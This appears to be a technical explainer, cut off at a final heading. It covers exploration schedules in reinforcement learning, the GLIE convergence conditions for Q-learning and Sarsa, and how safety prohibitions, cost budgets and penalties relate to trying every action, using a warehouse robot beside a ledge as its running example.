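# Exploration Schedules in Reinforcement Learning and Constraints That Forbid Actions

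## How a learner tries actions and estimates their value

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to behave from the consequences of its own actions rather than from worked answers. The program acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number called the reward. Over many rounds, it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists games, robotics, data-centre cooling, finance, healthcare and the fine-tuning of large language models among its uses. Because the reward arrives only after the action, the program has to try actions, including bad ones, to find out what they are worth. A bad action can lose a board game or wreck a robot on a loading dock.

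### A robot on a loading dock

Suppose a warehouse robot carries parcels from a shelf to a delivery bay. The short route runs along a narrow strip beside a ledge. The long route goes through an aisle between two racks and is one step longer.

| Where the robot is | Move | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | left | reaches the strip | 0 |
| Shelf | right | enters the aisle | 0 |
| Strip | ahead | delivers the parcel | 10 |
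| Strip | left | falls off the ledge | −50 |
| Aisle, first half | ahead | reaches the second half | 0 |
| Aisle, second half | ahead | delivers the parcel | 10 |
| Aisle, either half | left | bumps the rack, stays put | 0 |

A trip ends when the robot makes a delivery or falls. After a delivery the robot starts again at the shelf, and for now we assume that a technician puts it back after a fall.

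The places in the left column are the *states*, the moves are the *actions*, and a *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Each move here always has the same result, but real wheels slip, so in general action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, so if the battery level affects how the robot moves, the state has to include it.

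Rewards usually count for less the later they come. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies the reward once for every step of delay, so the learner tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, a delivery on the second step is worth 9 at the shelf and a delivery on the third step is worth 8.1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) also interprets γ as making the learner behave as if there were a probability of 1 − γ that everything stops at the next step.

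The central quantity is Q(s, a), the expected discounted total of rewards from taking action a in state s and then following some given policy. For the best possible policy the values, written Q∗, satisfy an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

> Q∗(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max_b Q∗(s′, b)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward. The value of an action is this reward plus the discounted value of the best action available afterwards. For the robot, this gives Q∗(strip, ahead) = 10 and Q∗(strip, left) = −50. At the shelf, the value is 9 for taking the strip and 8.1 for taking the aisle. A robot acting on these values would take the strip on every trip and never fall.

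### Two update rules

The robot does not know them. It starts from guesses, say zero everywhere, and corrects one guess after each step. *Q-learning*, which Watkins introduced in 1989, makes the correction like this:

> Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) ]

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence in the square brackets. *Sarsa*, a rule from 1994, takes its name from the five things it uses (state, action, reward, next state, next action):

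> Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here a′ is the action the learner actually takes next, and the two rules differ only in the term that contains it. Suppose the robot's estimates on the strip are already right, 10 for going ahead and −50 for going left, and that it has just rolled from the shelf onto the strip. Q-learning credits the move with 0.9 × 10 = 9, whatever the robot does next. Sarsa uses the next action, so it also credits the move with 9 if the robot goes ahead, but with 0.9 × (−50) = −45 if the robot goes left as an experiment.

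Q-learning is *off-policy*, meaning that it can estimate the value of a policy other than the one that produced its data. It needs only records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. As Murphy points out, these can come from an older version of the learner or from the logs of a system that never learned. The maximum in the formula gives the estimated value of the best next action, whether or not that action was taken. Sarsa is *on-policy*. It uses the action the robot actually takes next, so its estimates reflect the robot's current behavior, including its exploratory actions.

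The difference changes which route the robot learns to prefer. If the robot makes a random move one time in ten, and half of those moves on the strip go left, it falls with probability 0.05. The strip route is then worth 0.9 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50) = 6.3 from the shelf. The aisle is worth about 8.0, because a random move there only wastes a step. Sarsa therefore learns to prefer the aisle. Q-learning still prefers the strip, because the strip is better for a robot that doesn't experiment, so the robot has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of falling on each trip while it is still experimenting.

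In a standard example from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a learner crosses a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for each fall. When one move in ten is random, Q-learning learns the shortest path, right along the edge, but collects less reward during learning than Sarsa, which learns a longer path farther from the cliff. If the random moves are gradually reduced to zero, both methods end up on the shortest path. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) gives a three-state example in which exploration changes which of two actions is better, though the margins are small. For a learner that never explores, the first action is worth 75.8 and the second 74.9. When half of all actions are exploratory, the first is worth 58.6 and the second 58.8.

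Sarsa's caution is useful, but it does not prevent every fall. A Sarsa robot that prefers the aisle still picks the strip at random on one trip in twenty, and it goes over the edge on one in twenty of those trips, or one trip in 400 overall. The robot must also fall at least once before its estimates reflect the danger.

### Rules for exploring

A learner makes some random moves because a *greedy* learner, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate, can settle permanently on the wrong answer. Suppose the robot's estimates all start at zero and its first delivery happens to go through the aisle. The aisle's estimate soon rises above zero while the strip's stays there, so the robot never finds out that the strip is quicker. Greedy learning does sometimes work. Singh and colleagues mention a backgammon program that was then the best in the world, along with systems for elevator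 control and space-shuttle scheduling.

The usual remedy is *ε-greedy* exploration. With probability 1 − ε the learner takes the greedy action, and with probability ε it draws one at random from all m actions:

> probability of the greedy action = 1 − ε + ε/m
>
> probability of each other action = ε/m

The number ε is the *exploration rate*, the probability that the learner picks an action for some reason other than its estimated value. (The random draw may land on the greedy action anyway, hence the extra ε/m.)

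*Boltzmann* exploration uses the size of the estimates as well as their order:

> probability of action a in state s = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b. The rule is almost greedy when the temperature τ is near zero and almost uniform when τ is high. Murphy compares the two rules on a choice between two actions, with ε = 0.1 and τ = 1. The ε-greedy rule chooses the weaker action 5 per cent of the time, whether the estimated values are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The Boltzmann rule chooses it 45 per cent of the time in the first case and about 0 per cent in the second.

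The formula still gives a probability of about one in 3,000 for stepping off the ledge, and no finite estimate at a positive temperature makes it zero. More importantly, Boltzmann exploration makes a dangerous action less likely only once the estimates reflect the danger. On the first visit to the strip, both moves have an estimated value of zero, so the robot steps off the ledge with probability one half.

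An *exploration schedule* is the rule for how ε changes with time or with the number of visits to a state. Singh and colleagues divide exploration into two families. Under *decaying* exploration, the learner becomes greedier, so its actions can settle on the best ones, but it adapts more and more slowly if the warehouse changes. They call such a schedule GLIE, "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", when it still tries every action infinitely often. Under *persistent* exploration, such as a fixed ε, the learner stays adaptable but never stops making random moves.

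### When a mistake is final

So far, a technician has put the robot back after each fall. Simulators reset the learner in code, and in Sutton and Barto's grid, stepping off the cliff returns the learner to the start. An MDP is *communicating* when every state can be reached from every other under some policy, so the learner can recover from any single mistake. *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022) gives the usual measure of how far apart two states in such an MDP can be, the *diameter*. It is the expected number of steps the quickest policy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that number is largest.

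Without the technician, the floor below the ledge becomes a *trap*, a state or set of states from which the learner can't reach the rest of the environment. The diameter is then infinite. Singh and colleagues assume a communicating MDP because a learner has to revisit every state many times, which it can't do from inside a trap. Wachi and colleagues observe that this assumption fails in many practical applications because a learner often can't recover by itself from a catastrophic action.

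Without that assumption or any other information, no algorithm can guarantee high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. A learner that takes an untried action may end up in Hell, but one that avoids it may miss Heaven. Some theory avoids this problem by scoring the learner only on how well it does from its current state. Plaut and colleagues note the odd result that a learner in Hell then counts as a success, since all actions there are equally good.

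### Three things people call a safety constraint

The dock's manager wants the robot to stay off the floor below. There are at least three ways to write this requirement, and they are not equivalent.

A *prohibition* forbids an action in a given state, even if the learner could gain information or reward by taking it. On the strip, for example, the learner must never move left. Among the seven formulations that Wachi and colleagues review, the closest requires the cost at every step to stay within a limit with probability 1. This becomes a ban when the forbidden action has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and the limit is 0. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats problems in which the constraint also holds during training, so a robot on a real dock would have to obey the ban from its first trip. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes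 *explicit* constraints, which have a formula that a program can check, from *implicit* ones, which have no formula, so the system has to learn which actions are safe.

A *cost budget* limits the expected total of violations by requiring that the expected discounted sum of the costs not exceed a threshold ξ. If we ignore the discount and set ξ at one fall per hundred trips, the cautious Sarsa robot, with its one fall in 400, stays within the budget but still breaks the prohibition. Wachi and colleagues describe the cost budget as one of the most popular formulations in the field, partly because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward. So anyone who says that a learner "satisfies its safety constraint" may well mean only that it stays within a budget.

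A *penalty* subtracts from the reward without forbidding any action. The −50 in the table is a penalty, and its effect depends on its size. If the engineer had chosen −5, the strip would be worth about 8.3 to the exploring robot, compared with 8.0 for the aisle, and Sarsa would choose the strip despite the falls. *ROSARL* (2023) argues more generally that penalties set too low produce unsafe behaviour and penalties set too high can slow learning. An appendix to *CSPO* (2026) covers the related method of penalising a learner for exceeding a cost limit. With a smooth penalty, such as a quadratic one, the penalised problem typically matches the constrained one exactly only as the coefficient goes to infinity, but large coefficients make training noisier and policies overcautious.

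### Learning in the world

Most of this would not be a concern if the robot learned in a simulator and its makers then switched the learning off. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei wrote in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that training typically happened mostly or entirely in simulation. They expected it to move into the real world because things like human behaviour are difficult to simulate. A *deployed learner* is a system that still updates on the results of its own actions in the world, whether after each action or overnight from a log. A system that its developers train and then freeze is not a deployed learner and has no need to explore.

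The class includes more than robots. Murphy's examples include a program that chooses which advertisement to show on a web page and a clinical trial that chooses a treatment for each patient. Both are *contextual bandits*, problems in which an action affects the reward but not which state comes next. A bandit formally has no traps, because the treatment given to one patient doesn't affect which patient comes next. But the wrong drug can still harm the patient who receives it, so a prohibition can matter as much there as on the dock.

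A deployed learner has to perform well while it learns. Plaut and colleagues argue that finding a good policy is futile if the learner does irreparable damage on the way. Yet the classical proofs that Q-learning and Sarsa find the best policy require the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often. Is this requirement usable for a machine that will work for only a few years, and can it coexist with an instruction never to take a certain action?

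## The condition that every action is tried infinitely often

The robot keeps its estimates in a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each move it updates only the entry for the pair it has just tried. If it never rolls onto the strip, the entry for that move keeps the initial value the engineer entered. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that an action often goes untried when the current estimates make it look worthless. No theorem can guarantee that such an entry is right. If two warehouses differ only in what lies at the end of the strip, a robot that never goes there collects the same data in both and ends up with the same table, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

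A single try isn't enough either. Wheels slip, so after any finite number of tries, the robot may still have been unlucky. The learning target also changes as the robot learns. The first time the robot rolls onto the strip, Q-learning credits the move with 0.9 times the strip's estimated value, which is still zero, so the robot has to repeat the move after it has found out about the delivery. The *infinite-visit condition*, which requires endless tries, deals with both problems.

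### Step sizes

Let αₙ be the step size that the learner uses on its nth try of a given pair. The proofs make two assumptions about these numbers, known as the Robbins–Monro conditions:

> α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … = ∞
>
> α₁² + α₂² + α₃² + … < ∞

The first condition lets the estimate move fully away from its starting value. After n updates, the initial guess has a weight of (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ) in the estimate. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, this product never falls below one half, so an arbitrary guess permanently keeps at least half the weight.

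The second condition makes the noise in the estimate shrink to zero. A fixed step size of 0.1 meets the first condition but not the second, because each new reward moves the estimate a tenth of the way to the new target, however much evidence the robot already has. A step size of αₙ = 1/n meets both conditions and makes the estimate a plain average of the targets seen so far.

A step size can't exceed 1, and the learner applies it only to the pair it has just tried, so a thousand tries of a pair add at most a thousand to the first sum. The sum can be infinite only if the tries never stop. *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs* (Chang and Bansal, 2026) describes the step-size and visit conditions as interlocking for this reason. Its learner estimates the probability of reaching a target state instead of a discounted reward, and its proof has to exclude any region, other than the end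 of an episode, where the learner could circle forever. An ε-greedy learner caught in such a region would visit everything outside it only finitely often, and the sum for a pair it can't reach at all has no terms.

### What Q-learning and Sarsa need

To converge, Q-learning needs the conditions on infinite visits and step sizes, along with a finite MDP and well-behaved rewards. Because it is off-policy, the learner can otherwise act in any way, even fully at random, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. A robot that moved at random forever would eventually learn a perfect table but would keep falling off the ledge. Chang and Bansal draw the same distinction for a fixed ε. The greedy policy derived from their table eventually becomes optimal, but the policy the learner follows never does, because it keeps making random moves.

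Sarsa can't separate the two in this way, since it learns the value of its own behaviour. It finds the best policy only if it also comes to follow it. Singh and colleagues therefore define a policy as GLIE when it has two properties:

The learner executes each action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often. In the limit, the policy is greedy with respect to the learner's Q values, with probability 1.

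Their theorem assumes a finite communicating MDP, rewards with finite variance, values stored in a lookup table, and step sizes that meet the two conditions above. Under any GLIE policy, Sarsa's estimates then converge to Q∗ and the policy converges to an optimal one.

The proof treats Sarsa as Q-learning with a disturbance. Sarsa's target equals Q-learning's target plus the extra term

> γ [ Q(s′, a′) − max_b Q(s′, b) ]

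This term is zero when the next action a′ is greedy and negative or zero otherwise. For a robot that has just rolled onto the strip and then goes left at random, the term is 0.9 × (−50 − 10) = −54. With ε = 0.1 this happens one time in twenty, so the term averages −2.7, which is the difference between the strip's value of 9 for a robot that never explores and its value of 6.3 for one that does. Q-learning's updates shrink the largest error by a factor of γ on average. As exploration fades, non-greedy actions become rare while the estimates stay bounded, so the average term goes to zero and the error shrinks to zero.

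Q-learning with a GLIE policy also learns the right table and eventually the right behaviour. Singh and colleagues prove that Sarsa with a fixed ε converges too, but to the best policy for a learner that will keep exploring at that rate for ever, which is why the robot with ε = 0.1 settled on the aisle. They call learning with a fixed ε "somewhat self-contradictory" because the step sizes have to go to zero, so in the limit the learner still explores but no longer learns from the results.

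Property 1 applies only to states that the learner visits infinitely often. A common shorter version, given in the *Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, omits this condition and has the learner visit every state-action pair infinitely often. The two versions are equivalent in a communicating MDP. Singh and colleagues show that a learner that keeps trying every action in the states it keeps returning to can't stay inside one part of the environment, because some action leads out with positive probability.

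The two versions differ when there is a trap. Suppose the robot falls on its thirtieth trip and no technician comes. It has visited the shelf only thirty times, so property 1 doesn't apply there. If it then keeps trying every action available on the floor, and gradually settles on the best of them, its policy can still count as GLIE while its estimates for the dock remain badly wrong. The theorem excludes this case through its communicating assumption, which is not part of the definition.

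Some algorithms can fail even when every action is tried infinitely often. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe (2026) study a method that starts each episode with a chosen state and action, follows the greedy policy afterwards, and averages the total rewards. Their example has three states. Moving earns 1, staying earns nothing, and the best policy always moves. One episode in ten starts from a pair drawn uniformly at random, so every pair is tried infinitely often, and the step size of 1/n meets both step-size conditions. The other nine follow a sampling rule designed to make the method fail. From one set of initial estimates, 99.6 per cent of the runs converged to equal estimates for moving and staying in every state.

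The relative size of the updates causes this failure. While the runs are cycling among bad policies, they update the good action more often, so its step size shrinks faster. When noise pushes a run into the region where the best policy is greedy, the larger updates to the bad action let its estimate catch up. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that this version of the method does converge if the learner divides a common step size by the probability of choosing the action in that state. Q-learning and Sarsa have their own convergence proofs and don't need this correction, but trying every action infinitely often does not guarantee convergence for every learner.

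### Which schedules qualify

To become greedy in the limit, a learner has to let ε fall to zero, but if ε falls too fast, the learner stops exploring. Two results in probability theory, the *Borel–Cantelli lemmas*, can be used to determine how fast is too fast. According to the first, if the probabilities of a sequence of events add up to a finite number, then with probability 1 only finitely many of the events happen. According to the second, if the probabilities add up to infinity and the events are independent, then with probability 1 infinitely many of them happen.

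A learner's choices are not independent, because each one changes the estimates that guide later choices. Singh and colleagues therefore use the extended Borel-Cantelli lemma, which uses the probability of each event given everything that happened before it. With probability 1, infinitely many of the events happen exactly when these conditional probabilities add up to infinity.

Let n(s) be the number of visits to state s, and set ε = c/n(s) with c between 0 and 1. If the state has m actions, the learner picks each of them with probability at least c/(mn) on the nth visit. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. The learner therefore tries every action infinitely often while ε goes to zero, so the schedule is GLIE.

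The schedule ε = c/n(s)² fails the condition. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is only π²/6, or about 1.64, so by the first lemma the learner makes finitely many random moves in that state, and it may well never try one of the actions. If c = 0.5 and the robot prefers the aisle from its first visit to the shelf, it takes the strip on the nth visit with probability 0.25/n². The chance that it never takes the strip in an unlimited number of trips is 2/π, or about 64 per cent.

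Keeping ε above zero on every visit doesn't guarantee that every action is tried infinitely often, and c/n(s)² is a counterexample. *BlinkBud* (2025), which describes an earbud that detects hazards behind its wearer, tries to show that its sampling algorithm is GLIE by inferring infinite exploration from ε > 0 and a finite number of states and actions. The algorithm may still satisfy the condition, but this argument doesn't establish it.

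The same limit applies to Boltzmann exploration. Let C be the gap between the highest and lowest estimates in a state. At temperature τ, the action with the lowest estimate has a probability of at least exp(−C/τ)/m, which stays at or above 1/(mn) if τ is at least C/ln n. Singh and colleagues use τ = C/ln n(s), which goes to zero slowly enough. The inverse temperature, which sets how sharply the learner favours the best action, may therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of visits. If it grows twice as fast, the probability of the worst action falls roughly as 1/n², and the learner again stops trying it.

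On the strip, the gap between the estimates of 10 and −50 is 60. At the thousandth visit, the temperature is about 8.7, and the robot still has about a one in a thousand chance of stepping off the ledge.

### Counting visits instead of time

All these schedules depend on the number of visits to the state. A schedule that depends on the number of time steps, such as ε = c/t, does not meet the condition on the dock. Once the robot prefers the strip, it needs a random move at the shelf to enter the aisle and a second random move to bump the rack, each with a probability of about c/(2t). The product is of order 1/t², which has a finite sum over t, so the robot bumps the rack only finitely often. A slower schedule of c/√t would meet the condition here but would fail for an action that takes three random moves to reach.

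Visit counts avoid the problem because ε in each state falls only when the robot visits that state. The exploration probabilities at the shelf add up to infinity, so the robot enters the aisle infinitely often. Because it rarely visits the aisle, ε is still high there, and the exploration probabilities there also add up to infinity. The designer doesn't need to know in advance how often the robot will reach each state.

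Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024), in *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards*, use visit counts to decide when to explore, without an ε to tune. At time t, their learner finds the state-action pair with the fewest visits, N. If (ln t)/N exceeds a fixed threshold, the learner heads for that pair. Otherwise it acts greedily. If a pair is neglected, the ratio rises until the learner goes there.

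They also show that a visit may not improve the learner's estimate. In one of their examples, a learner walks along a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. It sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. Without pushing the button, it could collect the near coin forever and never correct its estimate. The proofs require infinitely many updates, so only visits that produce an update count.

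### Whether a cleverer learner could stop

The convergence theorems show that trying every action infinitely often is enough for certain algorithms to converge. They leave open whether a better algorithm could stop after trying each action a few hundred times.

*Small steps no more* (2025) analyses bandit learners that adjust a preference for each action after every reward and turn the preferences into probabilities. With any constant step size, such a learner samples at least two actions infinitely often. This follows from the update rule, without a separate exploration schedule. When there are only two actions, the paper uses this result to prove that the probability of choosing the better one tends to 1. It doesn't show that every good learner must try every action infinitely often.

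That evidence comes from Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. They consider a multi-armed bandit, in which a learner chooses again and again among a few options with unknown average rewards. Its *regret* is the expected reward that it has lost by not choosing the best option every time. Suppose that the learner does well on every problem in a broad class, in the sense that its regret after T rounds grows more slowly than any positive power of T. Then, for large T, the expected number of times that it tries an inferior option is at least about

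> ln T / KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from the inferior option show that they don't come from the best one. When each try either succeeds or fails, with success rate p for the inferior option and q for the best, it is

> KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

For success rates of 0.4 and 0.5, this gives 0.4 ln 0.8 + 0.6 ln 1.2, or about 0.0201. The logarithm of a million is about 13.8, so in a million rounds the learner has to try the inferior option about 690 times, which loses it about 69 successes. The theorem concerns the limit of large T, so 690 is a guide and not a strict minimum. The figure keeps growing slowly with the number of rounds, reaching about 1,030 in a billion. If the inferior option succeeds 49 per cent of the time instead of 40, the learner needs about 69,000 tries in a million rounds. In clinical trials, which Lai and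 Robbins call "a more worthy setting" than slot machines, each of these tries is a patient who receives the worse treatment.

The proof compares the real problem with a rival one, in which the 0.4 option actually succeeds slightly more than half the time and is therefore the best. After m tries of that option, a typical record from the real problem is less likely under the rival by a factor of about exp(−m KL). Suppose the learner usually makes only half the required number of tries, so that m = ½ ln T/KL and the factor is 1/√T. In the rival problem, the learner would see the same misleading record with a probability of roughly 1/√T and would then neglect the best option for nearly all T rounds. Its expected loss would be of order √T, a positive power of T. A learner that does well on both problems must therefore keep trying that option.

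The argument depends on requiring the learner to do well on the whole class of problems. A program that always chooses the first option has zero regret whenever that option is the best. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) explains that every lower bound of this kind needs an assumption that excludes learners specialised to a few problems.

The bound is also attainable. Lai and Robbins mention an earlier rule by Robbins for two options, which tries each one at fixed times that grow further apart and otherwise chooses whichever has the higher average. Its average reward approaches the best possible, but someone has to choose the fixed times without knowing the success rates. Their own rule tries an option again when an optimistic estimate of its value reaches the current leader's average. The number of times it tries each inferior option then grows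 as ln T/KL.

The schedule ε = c/n also gives a logarithmic number of random tries, but the multiplier can be far too small. With two options and c = 0.5, the learner randomly chooses the inferior one about 0.25 × ln T times, whereas the bound in the example is nearly 50 × ln T. Such a learner must either choose the inferior option many more times because its estimates wrongly favor it, or do badly on some problem in the class. GLIE gives the much weaker guarantee that the learner eventually gets to the right answer.

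Bandits have no states, and for decades researchers could extend the bound only to special kinds of MDP. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, extend it to communicating MDPs in general. A learner that does well on the whole class must explore inferior regions a logarithmic number of times and visit all the optimal regions more often than that. The bound also accounts for how the learner has to travel between these regions. Boone and Maillard prove separately that its exact constant is computationally hard to determine in general. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* shows that a learner can attain the bound. So the infinite-visit condition is not just an artefact of the Q-learning and Sarsa proofs, although these proofs require more than the lower bounds do, because every entry in the table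 must become correct.

The bound doesn't apply when the learner already knows that an action is worse. It depends on a rival problem in which the inferior action is the best, and Lai and Robbins assume that the class contains one. If a doctor knows from the start that the first treatment succeeds half the time and the second at most 45 per cent of the time, no such rival exists, and a learner loses nothing by never trying the second. Similarly, an engineer who has seen the ledge can rule out every warehouse in which going left from the strip is the better move, and the bound then sets no minimum on how often the robot must go left. If the engineer only suspects that the move is bad, the rival warehouse stays in the class, and a robot that never goes left can't be sure of doing well there.

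## What the condition tells us about a finite run

Suppose the warehouse keeps a complete log of the robot's first million trips. An inspector can't tell from this log whether the robot tries every action infinitely often, because the answer depends on what the robot does afterward. It meets the condition if it goes on to try every action in turn forever, but not if it never explores again, and either future could follow the same million trips. The same is true of a longer log, and of a log in which the robot has never entered the aisle.

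This difficulty is familiar to computer scientists who check running systems against written requirements. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, sorts requirements by what a finite record can establish. One counterexample refutes "always p", and one example confirms "at some point p", but no finite record can confirm or refute "infinitely often p". *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) gives the everyday example of a rule that every request must eventually be acknowledged, and concludes that no run-time monitor will ever be useful for it. A log can prove that the robot has broken the ban on going left from the strip, because the ban is an "always" requirement, but no log can prove that the robot has broken the infinite-visit condition.

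Adding a deadline creates a requirement that a finite log can refute. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) considers the requirement "p now, and p infinitely often", which a record can refute if p is false at the start. An engineer could similarly require a hundred tries of every action in the first month as well as infinitely many overall. The log could then show that the first month's quota was missed, but not that the infinite requirement failed. Recording the exploration rate at each step wouldn't show that either, because whether the rates have a finite sum over an infinite run doesn't depend on the first million of them.

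The inspector has to read the program instead. The exploration probabilities add up to infinity if the program sets ε = 0.5/n, where n is the number of visits to the state, but not if it sets ε to zero after some visit. Bollig draws the same contrast between model checking, which examines every infinite run that a model of the system allows, and monitoring, which observes one run as it happens. Reading the program is not quite enough, because the proofs also require a dock without traps. Since the company will eventually scrap the robot, the inspector can show at most that it would try everything infinitely often if it ran forever.

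### Passing the condition without learning

Suppose a state has ten actions and the robot uses ε = 0.5/n there. On the nth visit, it picks any given non-greedy action with probability 0.05/n. Over a million visits, the expected number of tries is

> 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.05 × 14.39 ≈ 0.72

If the action never becomes the greedy one, the chance that the robot hasn't tried it is about 49 per cent. The schedule meets the condition, but the robot would need a number of visits with more than 8,600 digits to try the action 1,000 times on average.

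Suppose the robot picks uniformly among the ten actions for its first 10,000 visits and never explores again. It tries each action about 1,000 times, but the schedule fails the condition. If one action succeeds half the time and another 40 per cent of the time, the worse one has the higher average after 1,000 tries each in only about three runs in a million. But if the second succeeds 49 per cent of the time, the worse one leads in about a third of runs, and the robot may never correct the mistake because it has stopped exploring.

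The engineer can repair the second schedule by switching to ε = 0.5/n after visit 10,000 instead of to zero. The schedule then meets the condition, but this adds only about two non-greedy moves over the next 990,000 visits. The robot learns almost nothing from those moves. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader point that results about infinitely many samples offer limited guidance on how much data a learner needs.

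### Counting the tries

The simplest substitute is a minimum number of tries for each action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and repeated tries are independent, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of tries m that is enough for the average to fall within d of the true value, except with probability p:

> m = ln(2/p) / (2d²)

Limiting the error to 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence takes 738 tries. This substitute is the easiest to check because an operator can read the number of tries from the log.

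The formula applies to a single action with an immediate reward. Over several steps, an action's estimated value also depends on estimates for later states, which have their own errors. Kearns and Singh show in *Finite-Sample Convergence Rates for Q-Learning and Indirect Algorithms* that the extra data needed can be modest. They assume a sampler that returns one result for every state-action pair at each call. For a fixed accuracy and confidence, the number of tries each pair needs then grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. That is far too few samples to model the environment well, but enough to find a nearly optimal policy.

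A robot on a dock has no such sampler. With a fixed ε of 0.1 and ten actions, it takes each non-greedy action with probability 0.01, so 1,000 samples of one action need about 100,000 visits to the state. If the robot makes a trip every two minutes, day and night, and visits the state once on each trip, that takes 139 days. If it visits the state on only one trip in a hundred, that takes 38 years.

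### The pair that comes up least often

Sample-size bounds for Q-learning express this difficulty through μ, the long-run share of steps that the learner spends on its least frequent state-action pair. *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* (2021) describes this pair as the information bottleneck. If all pairs come up equally often, 1/μ is the number of pairs, and otherwise it is larger. According to *Sample Complexity of Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2020), the number of steps needed grows in proportion to 1/μ, and in general no analysis can improve on this.

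The sharpest bound so far for the standard algorithm on a single run appears to be the one that Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, proves. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, it is enough for the learner to take

> H⁴/(μd²) + h

steps for every entry in its table to be within d of the right value, with high probability. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead that matter. The term h is the longest expected time for the process, run backwards, to get from one pair to another. The 2020 analysis had H⁵ in the first term, which *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* reduced to H⁴, and Peng's contribution is a smaller second term. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, a d of at most 1, initial estimates of zero, and a fixed behaviour policy under which every pair keeps coming up.

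With γ = 0.9, d = 0.1 and μ = 0.001, the first term is a billion steps, or about 32 years at one step per second, before including constants and logarithms. This is an upper bound, so the learner may need far fewer steps, and the formula is better for judging how the requirement scales than for predicting how long a run must be. The algorithm does scale this way on some problems, where, with a constant step size and enough data, its mean squared error after T steps can't fall faster than H⁴/(μT), ignoring logarithms.

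Peng also gives an example that isolates the error caused by missing a state-action pair. It has two states, and both actions always earn 1, so with γ = 0.9 every true value is 10. An entry that the learner has never updated is still zero, so the largest error in the table is 10, however accurate the other entries are. The probability that an entry has still not been updated after T steps is at least exp(−8T/h), whatever step sizes the learner uses.

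An operator can use the log to estimate the frequency of common pairs well, but μ depends on the pair that comes up least. If a pair hasn't come up in a million steps, its true frequency could be one in a million, one in a billion or zero. Peng gives a version of the method that removes part of this problem. It counts visits during the first half of the run, uses the smallest count to set the step size, and then learns from zero during the second half. The engineer no longer needs μ to choose the step size, but still needs μ and h to know how long the run must be.

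When μ is zero, the bound is infinite, so it guarantees nothing. This happens when a robot obeys the ban on the strip, because it never goes left there. Kearns and Singh suggest deleting every pair whose frequency is below some threshold and proving the guarantee for the smaller problem that remains. The learner then comes close to the best policy that uses only the remaining actions, but the theorem does not cover the deleted ones.

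Assuming a fixed behaviour policy is also awkward, because an ε-greedy learner changes its behaviour whenever its estimates change. In *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies*, Nanda and Chen (2025) analyse a learner that chooses actions uniformly at random with probability ε and otherwise uses a Boltzmann rule. Their only assumption about the environment is that some policy keeps returning to every state, and they show that Q-learning isn't guaranteed to converge without it. The number of samples needed grows as 1/d², as it does for a fixed policy, but depends more heavily on the exploration parameters. Their proof doesn't cover the plain ε-greedy rule, which jumps from one action to another when two estimates cross. To their knowledge, nobody had analysed that rule over a finite time.

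### E3 and R-max

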